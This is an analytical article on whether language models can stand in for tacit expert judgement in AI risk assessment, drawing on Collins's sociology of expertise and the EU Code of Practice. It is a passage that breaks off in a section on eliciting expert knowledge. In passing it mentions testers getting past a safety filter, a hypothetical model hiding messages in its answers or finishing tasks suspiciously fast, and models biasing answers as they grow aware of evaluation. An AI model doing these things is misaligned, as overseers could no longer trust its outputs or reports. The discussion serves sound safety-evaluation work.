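# Can language models stand in for tacit expertise in AI risk assessment?

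## What AI risk assessment asks of experts, and what makes expertise tacit

AI risk assessment means judging how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, how bad the harm could be, and whether the precautions are good enough. Developers do it before they release a new model, and outside evaluators and government institutes do it too. The harms that worry them most are rare or have never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down. Assessors therefore have few accident records to consult, so they rely on experts. Experts rely in part on tacit knowledge, which they use but have not put into words, or cannot.

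Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and can now write fluently about virology, hacking and risk analysis. Some researchers have begun asking these models for estimates they would otherwise get from people. Whether this is wise depends on what experts contribute to an assessment and how much of that anyone has written down.

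### From scenarios to a signature

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes AI risk assessment in detail. Developers of the most capable models can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, signatories promise to choose scenarios, test the model, interpret the results, estimate probability and harm, judge the safeguards, and sign a written conclusion.

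A hypothetical company has finished a model that is better at biology than its last one, and it wants to release it in six weeks. One risk it has to consider is that the model helps someone make a biological weapon.

The team starts by choosing scenarios, in which the attacker might be a lone graduate student, a cult with money and a rented laboratory, or a government. The Code requires the scenarios to be "appropriate" in number and detail, which its glossary defines, in effect, as suited to the purpose. Someone has to judge, for example, that the cult is worth modelling and the government is not, because a government has its own virologists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has no objective criterion for a sufficient set of scenarios. Analysts of biological weapons also have no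 equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques that analysts of cyberattacks share.

The company then tests the model with 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The model answers 70 correctly, compared with an average of 60 for specialists. The written rules for this step are fairly detailed. Testers must draw at least as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But the testers have no rule for deciding when they have tried hard enough.

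When the team reads the results, 11 of the 30 wrong answers turn out to be refusals. Under the Code, evaluation teams need the staff and budget to look for refusals and software bugs that lower a score. The 70 right answers are harder to interpret. A virologist on the team looks through them and says that most of the questions concern mistakes a beginner would get past anyway after a week of trial and error, and that the test leaves out what really stops beginners. She knows this from having watched a lot of them.

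The estimate of probability and harm relies on the virologist most heavily. One method that Jackson and colleagues describe breaks a scenario into how often someone tries, the chance that they get through every step, and the damage if they do. Suppose the attack has four steps, and the experts put the chance of getting through each one, given success so far, at 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 without AI. Multiplied together, these mean that 2% of attempts succeed. With the new model, the experts change the figures to 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 5.8%, nearly three times the baseline. If the virologist then lowers the second figure alone from 0.4 to 0.3, the result drops to 4.3%, a little over twice the baseline. The company has no test result that would show which of her two figures is right.

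Her uncertainty about one step is also related to her uncertainty about the others. A model that turns out to be better than expected at one part of an attack is probably better than expected at the rest, yet most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Correcting this means considering every pair of parameters, and *n* parameters have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is ten for five parameters and forty-five for ten. A signatory may instead give a qualitative rating such as "moderate", but someone still has to judge which rating fits.

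As a safeguard, the company has a filter that blocks dangerous questions. Hired testers attacked it for two weeks and got past it once, through a gap that the company has since closed. The Code's standard is "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". One break-in over two weeks could mean that the filter is strong or that the testers were not very good, and knowing the testers helps to tell which.

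Finally, an executive approves a report that must include the safety margin, a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk in their safety framework and log any change to that framework. These requirements constrain them, but the size of the safety margin only has to be "appropriate".

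The Code also sets out who should do the testing, apparently because rules could not cover every case. Its indicative qualifications are a doctorate or equivalent research experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field. These mostly measure time spent among people who do the work, which makes sense if part of what an evaluator needs is hard to get any other way.

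### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot say how. Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Polanyi's line could mean either that people cannot tell everything they know at one moment, or that some of it can never be put into words.

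The sociologist Harry Collins has studied that difference for about four decades, starting with the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years, and other laboratories set about building their own. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put the cost of the equipment at £500 to £2,000 and estimated that anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not.

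The published papers included machining instructions for the electrodes and even manufacturers' part numbers, according to a passage from Collins's 2010 book quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*. Yet nobody built a working laser from written sources without also spending time with someone who already had one.

The written description omitted, among other things, that the lead at the top of the laser had to be short. A longer lead has more inductance, which slows the electrical pulse, and the pulse has to end before an arc can form in the gas. A circuit diagram shows that two components connect but gives the reader no reason to wonder how long the wire between them is. Physicists who copied a working laser built in a short lead, some without knowing that its length mattered.

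Collins offered his small study as an illustration. He visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build one device. The study is good evidence that those papers were not enough, but it doesn't show that no paper could have been, since one more sentence about the lead would have removed that particular obstacle.

Thornton raises a sharper objection, asking how anyone could have had knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise, if nobody knew that it mattered. The short lead looks like a by-product of copying. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) calls such cases "unrecognized knowledge", where one person does something right without realising its importance and a visitor picks up the habit. Whatever we call it, the laser built from the diagram does not work, and an interviewer would not have learned why from the successful builders, because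 they did not know that the lead mattered.

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is knowledge that someone could write down but nobody has. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or they don't realise that a colleague needs to be told. He now puts much of what the laser builders knew in this category. In the invented release decision, whoever wrote the biology test might know that six of the answers are disputed but never have mentioned it. Some relational knowledge in this field is deliberately kept secret, and participants in the 2026 workshop favoured keeping detailed attack scenarios within trusted technical bodies.

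Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in bodily skill. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist who is off balance by an angle α at speed *v* stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/α. No human can ride by computing this, but a robot with fast enough reactions might, so Collins thinks somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle. A virologist's feel for handling delicate laboratory material is partly somatic.

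Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic tacit knowledge, but riding it through traffic in Amsterdam or Delhi takes collective tacit knowledge, because it depends on local habits about who gives way and how to catch a driver's eye. Collins believes that nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow. He uses the example of a master baker to argue that machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how much imperfection is acceptable in the finished product. The release decision seems to require a similar judgement, because an acceptable margin of safety depends on what regulators, rival developers and the public currently regard as reckless, and their views change.

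The three kinds usually occur together, as Collins argues against a reviewer who had classified a whole craft as just one of them. The virologist's estimate of 0.3 probably draws on all three.

Thornton also objects to the robot cyclist, arguing that its success shows something about cycling but nothing about what a human cyclist knows. Collins's focus on the task is right for asking whether a machine could do an expert's job, but asking what happens to experts who stop practising requires Thornton's focus on what the person knows.

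### Doing the work, talking about it, and knowing whom to trust

There are also different kinds of expertise. One is contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field. An engineer has it if they can take a model that scores badly on a hacking test and raise its score a lot by rebuilding the software tools around it.

Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to do their work. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, places it between book knowledge and bodily skill, and argues that people learn it through immersion in practitioners' talk. For example, a policy analyst who has sat in an evaluation team's meetings for years may be able to explain why a high score is misleading but still not know how to run the test.

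Meta-expertise is skill in judging which experts, papers or claims deserve attention. The head of the release review needs it when two virologists give 0.1 and 0.4 for the same step and there is time to follow up with only one.

This last skill can be tacit as well. In his 2001 paper, Collins followed physicists in Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after a tap. The Russians had claimed a quality factor of up to 400 million, and for about 20 years nobody in the West could match it. The Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, then hosted a Russian colleague in their laboratory for a week, and got no high reading either time. They tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal he had left behind. When they wrote to him about their failures, he replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

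The emails and failed readings looked bad, and someone with nothing else to go on might reasonably have stopped trusting him. They kept trusting him because they had watched him work, and in June 1999, with him back in the laboratory, they measured a value above 100 million. Such trust must also be misplaced sometimes, and one success doesn't show how often.

### Three meanings of "stand in"

People who propose that a language model stand in for an expert may mean any of three arrangements, and good evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

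If the company replaced the virologist with a model and let it supply the 0.3 or the 0.4, it would want evidence that the model is about as accurate as she is on the questions that matter, including unusual ones, because nobody would be left to notice a bad answer. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the model making the estimates would come from the same family of systems as the system being assessed, and its answers might become biased as models grow more aware of how people evaluate them.

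The company might instead keep the virologist and two colleagues and add the model to their panel, which is too small. The model need not be as good as they are, so long as it makes different mistakes. If each of *n* estimates has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of the estimates has error variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. For ten independent estimates, this is 0.1σ². For ten whose errors correlate at 0.8, it is 0.82σ², hardly better than a single estimate. In simulated expert panels, researchers run a language model several times, tell it to answer as a different expert each time, and combine the results. The formula matters most for these panels because ten runs of one model may well share most of their errors.

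The model might also only check the expert's work. The virologist writes down her estimate and her reasons, and the model looks for arithmetic errors, papers she has missed, and figures that contradict earlier ones. It could be useful for this even if it couldn't produce a decent estimate itself. To judge how well this works, we would need to know how many real mistakes the model finds, how many false alarms it raises, and whether she keeps thinking for herself. Through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, the model could end up replacing her judgment without anyone having decided that it should.

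### Why the question has become practical

People with deep knowledge of a risk such as biological weapons are scarce. According to participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, people who also understand AI development are scarcer still, and useful estimates need both kinds of knowledge. Jackson and colleagues expect an understanding of AI to spread, so this shortage may ease. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes the same gap in ordinary organisations: a hospital that adopts a diagnostic system may have clinicians who know medical risk and data scientists who know AI, but nobody who knows both.

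Consulting the available experts is slow, and a developer may have another model ready before a panel has finished assessing the first. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' estimates and reasons, also requires an experienced facilitator and a lot of money, whether it takes one session or the repeated rounds of a Delphi study.

Meanwhile, the formal demands have grown. Signatories of the European Commission's Code commit to "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling and risk estimation. Jackson and colleagues complain that the Code leaves "state of the art" undefined, which is slightly unfair because the glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". But this definition doesn't specify a method, so a developer cannot learn from it whether to convene a panel, build a statistical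 model or question a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission would start enforcing the Act's rules for such models.

The drafters evidently expected qualified outside evaluators to be scarce. If a developer searches for them early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, it may go ahead without them, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty.

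One response is to reduce the amount of judgement an assessment needs. Murphy and Matthews propose 64 observable factors, meant mainly for organisations outside the AI industry. To assess the risk of a bias incident, for example, an assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, and how often such incidents have happened before, rather than estimating the likelihood directly. This should help with knowledge that a careful person could already have written down. But one of the factors is "source data quality", and somebody still has to judge how good the data are and how much that should count.

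Simulating experts is a more ambitious response. Some workshop participants were uneasy about it because the method is new and has little validation. There was also a strong desire at the workshop to find out whether it works, because there are too few experts to ask.

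## What theories of tacit knowledge predict about language models

If experts learn much of their judgement by talking to one another, then a language model, which learns from text, should lack some of it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne use this idea to argue that models will be least reliable where knowledge is newest. That would count against relying on them for AI risk assessment, where most of the knowledge is only a few years old.

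### Why new knowledge might be out of reach

Collins and Thorne conclude that language models should do well on settled questions, where there is plenty of text and it mostly agrees, and badly on new ones. They argue that when a scientific idea is new, almost nobody has written about it, and a small group of specialists who trust one another discuss it mostly in conversation. In their view, specialists learn which ideas to take seriously by joining these discussions, so this skill is collective tacit knowledge. Language models learn from statistical patterns in text and don't take part in the discussions.

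The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that a model cannot infer the specialists' judgement from what they do write. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might stumble on similar criteria this way, but reply that physicists would not be comfortable relying on the method, because a measure of what is common in text would rule out every radical new idea. Physicists' discomfort doesn't show that the method fails, so this premise is the weakest point in the argument.

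Collins and Thorne also make an exception for "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, where computers can contribute because researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Sciences bound up with policy are the opposite case. The study of Covid lockdowns, for example, depends so much on how people behave and what they value that Collins and Thorne find it "very hard to see how computers could contribute". AI risk assessment is new and bound up with policy, so on their account it is about the worst field to use a model in.

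### The paper that ten physicists ignored

Their main example comes from the search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. Detectors such as LIGO look for them by sending laser light down long tubes with the air pumped out. Late in 2010 a university physicist sent Collins a published paper claiming that such detectors could never work, because the effect would appear only if the light travelled through a material.

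In *Rejecting knowledge claims*, Collins describes emailing the paper to a dozen specialists and asking what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, though one had praised it, saying "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." Only one said he could dismiss it at once on technical grounds. Collins drew on their answers and his own knowledge of the field to compile eight reasons for ignoring the paper.

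He inferred one of these himself, that training had steered the physicists towards certain journals and authors and away from others. A model has no such reading habits and will process whatever someone gives it. But its training data contains far more mainstream than fringe physics, which may push its answers in the same direction.

Another reason was style. One physicist thought the abstract was "protesting too much". Collins regards this sense of style as tacit, but a model could plausibly learn it from examples, as people seem to. *Automating the Horae* (2016) quotes a moderator at arXiv, the website where physicists post papers before publication, as saying that they had developed a kind of "neural network" for spotting bad papers after more than ten years as a journal editor.

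Three more reasons were that the physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or his related papers. Collins hadn't either, but he could conclude nothing from this because he didn't know which names a physicist should recognise. A model that can search the web might do better. It could find that the journal had published a declaration against censorship by the scientific establishment, and that arXiv had put the author's latest 40 papers in its "general physics" section, which physicists take less seriously. But it would have to recognise that these facts mattered, and even an experienced physicist from another field who searched for the author's name saw "no obvious red flags".

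The author also had little record of accomplishment. Some of the specialists checked this online, and a model could do the same if it had information on which journals the specialists respect. It could also count citations to test the complaint that the paper mostly cited its own author and a small circle of others. Nobody has a rule for how many such citations are too many, and one of the physicists pointed out that Collins cites himself about as often.

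The last of the eight reasons was that attacks on relativity had passed their "sell-by date", and it was the only one Collins could use himself. A model could surely use it too, since physicists have been defending relativity in print for a century.

So a current model could probably apply most of the reasons, at least roughly, and reject the paper. Collins and Thorne did not give the paper to a current model, and a correct answer today would prove little because Collins has published the reasons.

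Joseph Weber's case would have been harder to judge. Weber pioneered the search for gravitational waves, and in 1996 he published a paper linking waves he believed he had detected to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016) recalls in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that when he asked around the field about the paper, he turned out to be the only person who had read it. Weber's colleagues had taken some of his earlier claims seriously, but by then he had lost their trust. An outsider could not have learned this from the paper, and in 2015 it still passed arXiv's automated screening. That software was much cruder than a current language model, but a better reader would have faced the same problem, because the important fact was what other physicists thought of Weber.

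Collins's study is good evidence about how specialists choose what to read, but it doesn't show whether the physicists were right or how often specialists choose well. He takes no position on the physics, and one of his respondents admitted to the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein".

A safety team makes similar choices. Suppose the company from the earlier example has a week left before release and time to investigate only one of three warning signs. An outside researcher has posted a polished report claiming that the model hides messages in its answers. The model's score on a hacking test has jumped from 20% to 45%. An engineer has mentioned over lunch that the model is finishing some long tasks suspiciously quickly.

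A language model that had read all the documents would probably choose the report or the test score. The engineer's remark isn't in the documents. Someone who had been on the team for two years might know that the hidden messages were a formatting bug that colleagues tracked down last spring and never wrote up. They might also know that the score rose because somebody had improved the software around the model, and that the engineer rarely raises the alarm and was right the last two times.

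The sell-by date, probably the easiest of the eight reasons for a model to apply in physics, could therefore be one of the hardest in AI safety. Claims about relativity have had decades to become outdated in public, but a claim about a particular AI system can become outdated within a month without anyone outside the company knowing.

Ignoring a real safety warning is also more serious than ignoring a good physics paper, because people may get hurt, whereas a discovery may only come late. A safety team should therefore follow up more strange claims than a physicist would. One of Collins's respondents had about 800 papers waiting in a folder. A model has no such backlog and could at least take a first look at everything, even if it judges poorly what matters.

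### Answering like a physicist

Collins himself is a test case for fluency without practice. He had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, but he could not do their calculations, help build their apparatus or contribute to their papers. In a test reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered seven technical questions written by a specialist. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, unlabelled, and tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two chose Collins as the physicist.

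By 2015 Collins suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he set up a larger test with eight new questions and a maximum score of 32. He reports that four specialists marked the answers in random order and gave three fellow specialists an average of 27 and him 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17.

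If Collins could answer like a specialist without ever touching a detector, then lacking hands or a laboratory does not by itself stop a model from doing so. But he had learned from years of conversation, so we can't tell from his success whether reading would have been enough. The best of the astronomers had relied on seminars, committee papers and popular articles, and still scored far below the specialists. Occasional reading evidently wasn't enough, although a model reads far more than they did.

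Both tests involved one unusual man and a few questions. They also measured only interactional expertise, and a model that discusses virology convincingly may be no better at judging what happens in the lab.

The scores depended heavily on who marked the answers. When two social scientists with no background in the subject marked the 2015 answers, every group got between 17 and 20. An executive who is impressed by a model's account of a laboratory procedure is in much the same position as those markers, so the company still needs its virologist to judge whether the account is any good.

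One of Collins's mistakes was to think that the main reason to put a detector underground was to escape the changing gravitational pull of moving air. This had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but specialists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the bigger problem. Outdated answers are a familiar problem with language models, and a model trained on old text could make the same mistake. Reading could correct it, however, because the newer view is in a review article from 2011.

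Collins also tested a group of language models in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) by asking them to write up an imaginary LIGO discovery, the merger of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected the merger, because a system that heavy produces waves at too low a frequency. Collins told the models that the discovery was real, so they may have failed partly because they were too willing to go along with the user, which would still be a serious fault in a risk assessor.

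### Models steered towards fringe science

The main experiment in the same article concerns a model that works from texts someone else has chosen. The team consisted of Collins, Thorne, the physicists Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, and Paul Newbury, a company director. Grote and Sutton picked twenty papers from viXra, a website for work outside the scientific mainstream. Ten were on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and whose value no accepted theory explains.

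Thorne and Newbury then made two customised versions of ChatGPT, using GPT-5.1, and gave each one a set of ten papers. They instructed both to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead a reader back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the rest of the work took a few more hours.

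The two physicists wrote eleven questions and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the customised versions scored between 0 and 2. One question was whether any formula gives the fine-structure constant. Ordinary ChatGPT answered that no valid one exists, while the customised version offered several.

Collins and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and it does show that a model is easy to steer. It is weaker evidence about the model's judgement, because the team told the model not to compare the papers with anything else. A physics student who followed the same instructions would also have written nonsense. To test whether a model can recognise fringe science, the team could have supplied the same papers without comment and asked it which ones to believe.

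The marking also has limits. The physicists who marked the answers had picked the papers and written the questions, so they could almost certainly tell which answers came from viXra. The non-physicists on the team could not see the difference without help, and the team infers from this that the public would be fooled, but it did not test ordinary readers.

The result matters most for risk assessment when the developer chooses what the assessing model reads. A company that gave a model only its own favourable test reports, and told it to rely on them, would probably get a fluent, favourable assessment. A human expert given the same reports would know they were incomplete and could call a colleague.

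### Do models improve only when the written record does?

Collins and Thorne also make a bolder claim: "LLMs seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer." On this view, a model suddenly becomes able to solve a problem because people have written down the solution or its developers have added it by hand.

Collins and Thorne illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it recommended switching even though the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly, but Collins and Thorne suspect that these versions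 drew on the online discussion of Fraser's puzzle.

So they invented a new one, set after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried recommended switching to improve the chance of winning the car. They also gave the puzzle to people, and all ten whose answers they counted considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. They excluded four other replies, two that gave no explanation and two from people who got stuck on the original puzzle.

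The difference is striking, but it cannot establish Collins and Thorne's explanation. They expect future models to solve the apocalypse puzzle because their own article will have put it into the record, so a later success could not count against them. Collins also made up a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. This fits their explanation badly, because presumably nobody had written about that, and they admit that the success is puzzling. A fairer test would keep a set of new problems secret and give them to successive generations of models.

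Mathematics has since provided something close to that test, because an unsolved problem has no recorded solution to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The model is very unlikely to have found a construction that was new to her in something a human had written, so the bold claim is wrong as it stands.

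Collins and Thorne could answer that mathematics is hypernormal, which they define as a science where progress needs time and resources rather than creativity. But inventing a new construction for a famous problem looks creative. If a field counts as hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, the theory no longer predicts where machines will succeed.

They could also point out how much these proofs rely on earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted another OpenAI proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), but complained that it did not properly credit the work it rested on. But human mathematicians build on earlier work too, and nobody concludes from this that their ability improves only when the literature does.

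Elsewhere in the article, Collins and Thorne more carefully limit their claim to a certain class of apparent improvements, and accept that better designs, larger models and new training methods bring real ones. The proofs don't contradict this narrower claim, but it gives much less reason to expect models to stay behind.

In mathematics, unlike most fields, a model can follow rules from known results to new ones, and a checker can show whether it has made a mistake without relying on any mathematician's opinion. *faking versus making*, a blog post about Collins's imitation test, guesses for a similar reason that mathematics and logic will differ from fields where authorities disagree and accepted results get overturned.

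Philosophers also disagree about whether text alone could give a model tacit knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can acquire it in the sense Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies was interested in how people follow rules of grammar they cannot state. Roughly, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single state inside them causes all the behaviour that fits it. A child tacitly knows a rule for plurals if one underlying mechanism makes them say "cats", "dogs" and "wugs", but not if they have memorised each word separately.

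This claim is about a model's internal structure, whereas Collins's collective tacit knowledge is about where a skill comes from and who keeps it up to date. Both could be right, since a model might have tacit knowledge of English grammar, as Davies defines it, without knowing which engineer to believe. But Budding's argument counts against treating "it's only statistics" as an objection in itself, because learning from statistics might produce the sort of mechanism Davies describes.

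### Judgement without a proof checker

The narrower claim is that models lack the judgement experts share only in conversation, and that this matters most in fields where nothing else can correct a mistake. AI risk assessment is such a field, because no program can check whether the virologist should have written 0.3 or 0.4, and an experiment to settle it would be too dangerous.

There seem to be no direct replies to Collins and Thorne yet, but several studies test the premise that a model cannot recover tacit judgement from written traces. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, agree that knowing which ideas deserve attention is collective tacit knowledge, but they tried to teach it to models without any conversation. They reduced recent articles from eight social sciences to the research question and the theory behind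 it, and asked models which of four journal tiers had published each one. To train a model, they showed it a few thousand other examples labelled only with the correct tier.

In management research, the best of the specially trained models scored 59.2%, where guessing would score 25%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. Eleven leading models given written instructions but no special training averaged 31.1%.

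This is the best evidence against Collins and Thorne's fourth premise. A small model trained on the editors' decisions learned a pattern that the written instructions did not convey. Training a model to reason in words before answering didn't help much, as it reached only 40.3%. However, the models that were not trained on such decisions scored poorly, which is roughly what Collins and Thorne would expect, and a company that asks a chatbot for a risk estimate is using a model of this kind.

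The comparison is also unfair to the editors, who had not practised on thousands of labelled examples. A journal's tier is only a rough guide to an idea's quality.

The larger difficulty is that AI risk assessment has no comparable record of past decisions. Developers have made far fewer release decisions than editors have made decisions about articles, and outsiders rarely see the full reasons. Old decisions also become less useful for training. When Gong and colleagues trained one of their models on articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, partly because the journals had raised their standards. Standards in AI safety probably change faster. A model trained on another field might still help, since *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) found that a model trained to predict which papers attract citations also did well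 in fields it had not seen.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing models on new knowledge. They gave models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas in 2026. In the literature they cited, the proposals resembled the 2026 papers about 26% as closely as those papers resembled one another. For ideas, the figure was 18%.

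The models often found the right problems but seldom the specific approaches that researchers went on to try. Giving them a map of the field helped little. Experts who reviewed a sample of the proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest marks to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that the models' different ideas were not as good as the researchers'.

Collins and Thorne's theory predicts a gap like this, since by the end of 2025 many of those researchers would already have been discussing their 2026 papers with colleagues. But the study cannot separate the effect of missing those discussions from the effect of poor judgement. Some of the models were also cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may do better. The theory fits badly with the finding that models trained recently enough to have seen some of the 2026 papers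 matched fewer of their ideas than older models did. A fuller written record therefore did not help by itself.

On this evidence, the narrower claim holds only in a weaker form. Models can learn some tacit judgement from records of what experts did, so conversation is not the only way to learn it. But where those records are thin, as they are for AI risk, we still have good reason to expect a model to miss what experts tell only one another.

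### Putting a model among the experts

Collins and Thorne do not regard this as a permanent barrier. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) suggested that models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire something like a human upbringing. In the 2026 article, Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in a community such as the gravitational-wave physicists, where it would learn from conversation as Collins did over 45 years. They would find this exciting as research, but they think it would be dangerous to feed speech into models in bulk, because expert groups control who gets a say and a model absorbing everyone's conversation would have no such control.

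In their view, even a model inside the right group would lack the training in physics as a whole that physicists get before they specialise, which teaches them what a normal career, journal or argument looks like. Collins, who never had that training, scored almost as well as the specialists on technical questions but could use only one of the eight reasons for ignoring the fringe paper.

The gap between language models and human assessors may be smaller in AI risk assessment, because few of the assessors have had a long apprenticeship either. Under the European Commission's Code, three years of relevant work can be enough to qualify.

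Collins's later experience suggests that access to written messages would not be enough. When LIGO picked up its first signal, in September 2015, he was on the physicists' email list and saved 104 messages from the first two days, sent by 45 people, about 20 of whom he knew. Collins writes that he could no longer tell how seriously to take many of the messages, because he didn't know the senders or their reasons for writing. When he told one physicist that an argument seemed very weird, the physicist agreed but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it.

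A model with access to an AI company's internal staff discussions would also start without knowing the people involved. Unlike Collins, it could read years of old messages in an afternoon and compare each person's predictions with what happened. To test whether this makes up for not knowing the people, the company could give the model last year's internal warnings, without their outcomes, and ask it which ones turned out to matter.

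## Studies of how expert knowledge is drawn out and how accurate it is

When an AI company has too few past decisions for a model to learn from, it can ask its experts how they decide. If they could explain this fully, a language model could work from the explanation, and tacit knowledge would matter much less. Researchers have been trying to get such explanations since the 1970s, when they needed them to build expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases.

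### Why expert systems ran short of knowledge

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, to advise doctors on serious infections. It had about 500 rules. One rule applied when bacteria were found in a normally sterile part of the body and had probably entered through the gut. It gave a strength of 0.7 out of 1 to the conclusion that the bacteria belonged to a group called *Bacteroides*.

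In expert systems, the program that applied the rules was fairly simple. Getting the rules from specialists took much longer, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of this work at Stanford, called this step, known as knowledge acquisition, the bottleneck. Peter Jackson's textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems* estimates that interviews yield two to five rules a day, so 500 rules would take 100 to 250 days.

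The interviewers didn't know enough medicine to ask the right questions, and the doctors had never thought of their work as a set of rules. The doctors tended to give the textbook version first. When the program got a case wrong, they remembered an exception, and adding it could break rules that had worked before. They also had to supply numbers such as the 0.7, and they could not check these any better than the virologist in the earlier example can check her 0.3.

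Rules went out of date too. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure customers' computer orders, and its staff had to keep rewriting the rules as the products changed. AI models change at least as fast as computers did in the 1980s.

Still, a program can do a narrow task well enough with rules that leave out some of what an expert knows. In 1979 Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge proposed treatments for ten meningitis patients, without telling them that some came from a computer program, MYCIN. The specialists accepted 65% of MYCIN's proposals, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The sample was small, and choosing an antibiotic for meningitis is a far more settled problem than judging a new AI model.

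### Asking about one hard case

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, got better answers by asking about particular fires than by asking how commanders decide in general. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor turned this approach into a procedure in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989). The interviewer and the expert usually go over one incident four times, which takes around two hours.

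The interviewer asks for an incident in which the expert's own skill made a difference, and the expert tells the story without interruption. They then build a timeline together and mark the moments when the expert's view of the situation changed, or when someone else might have acted differently. On the third pass, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at each of these moments, what they expected to happen next, and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier case. On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as whether the commander would have sent the crew in if the smoke had been darker, or what a beginner would have got wrong.

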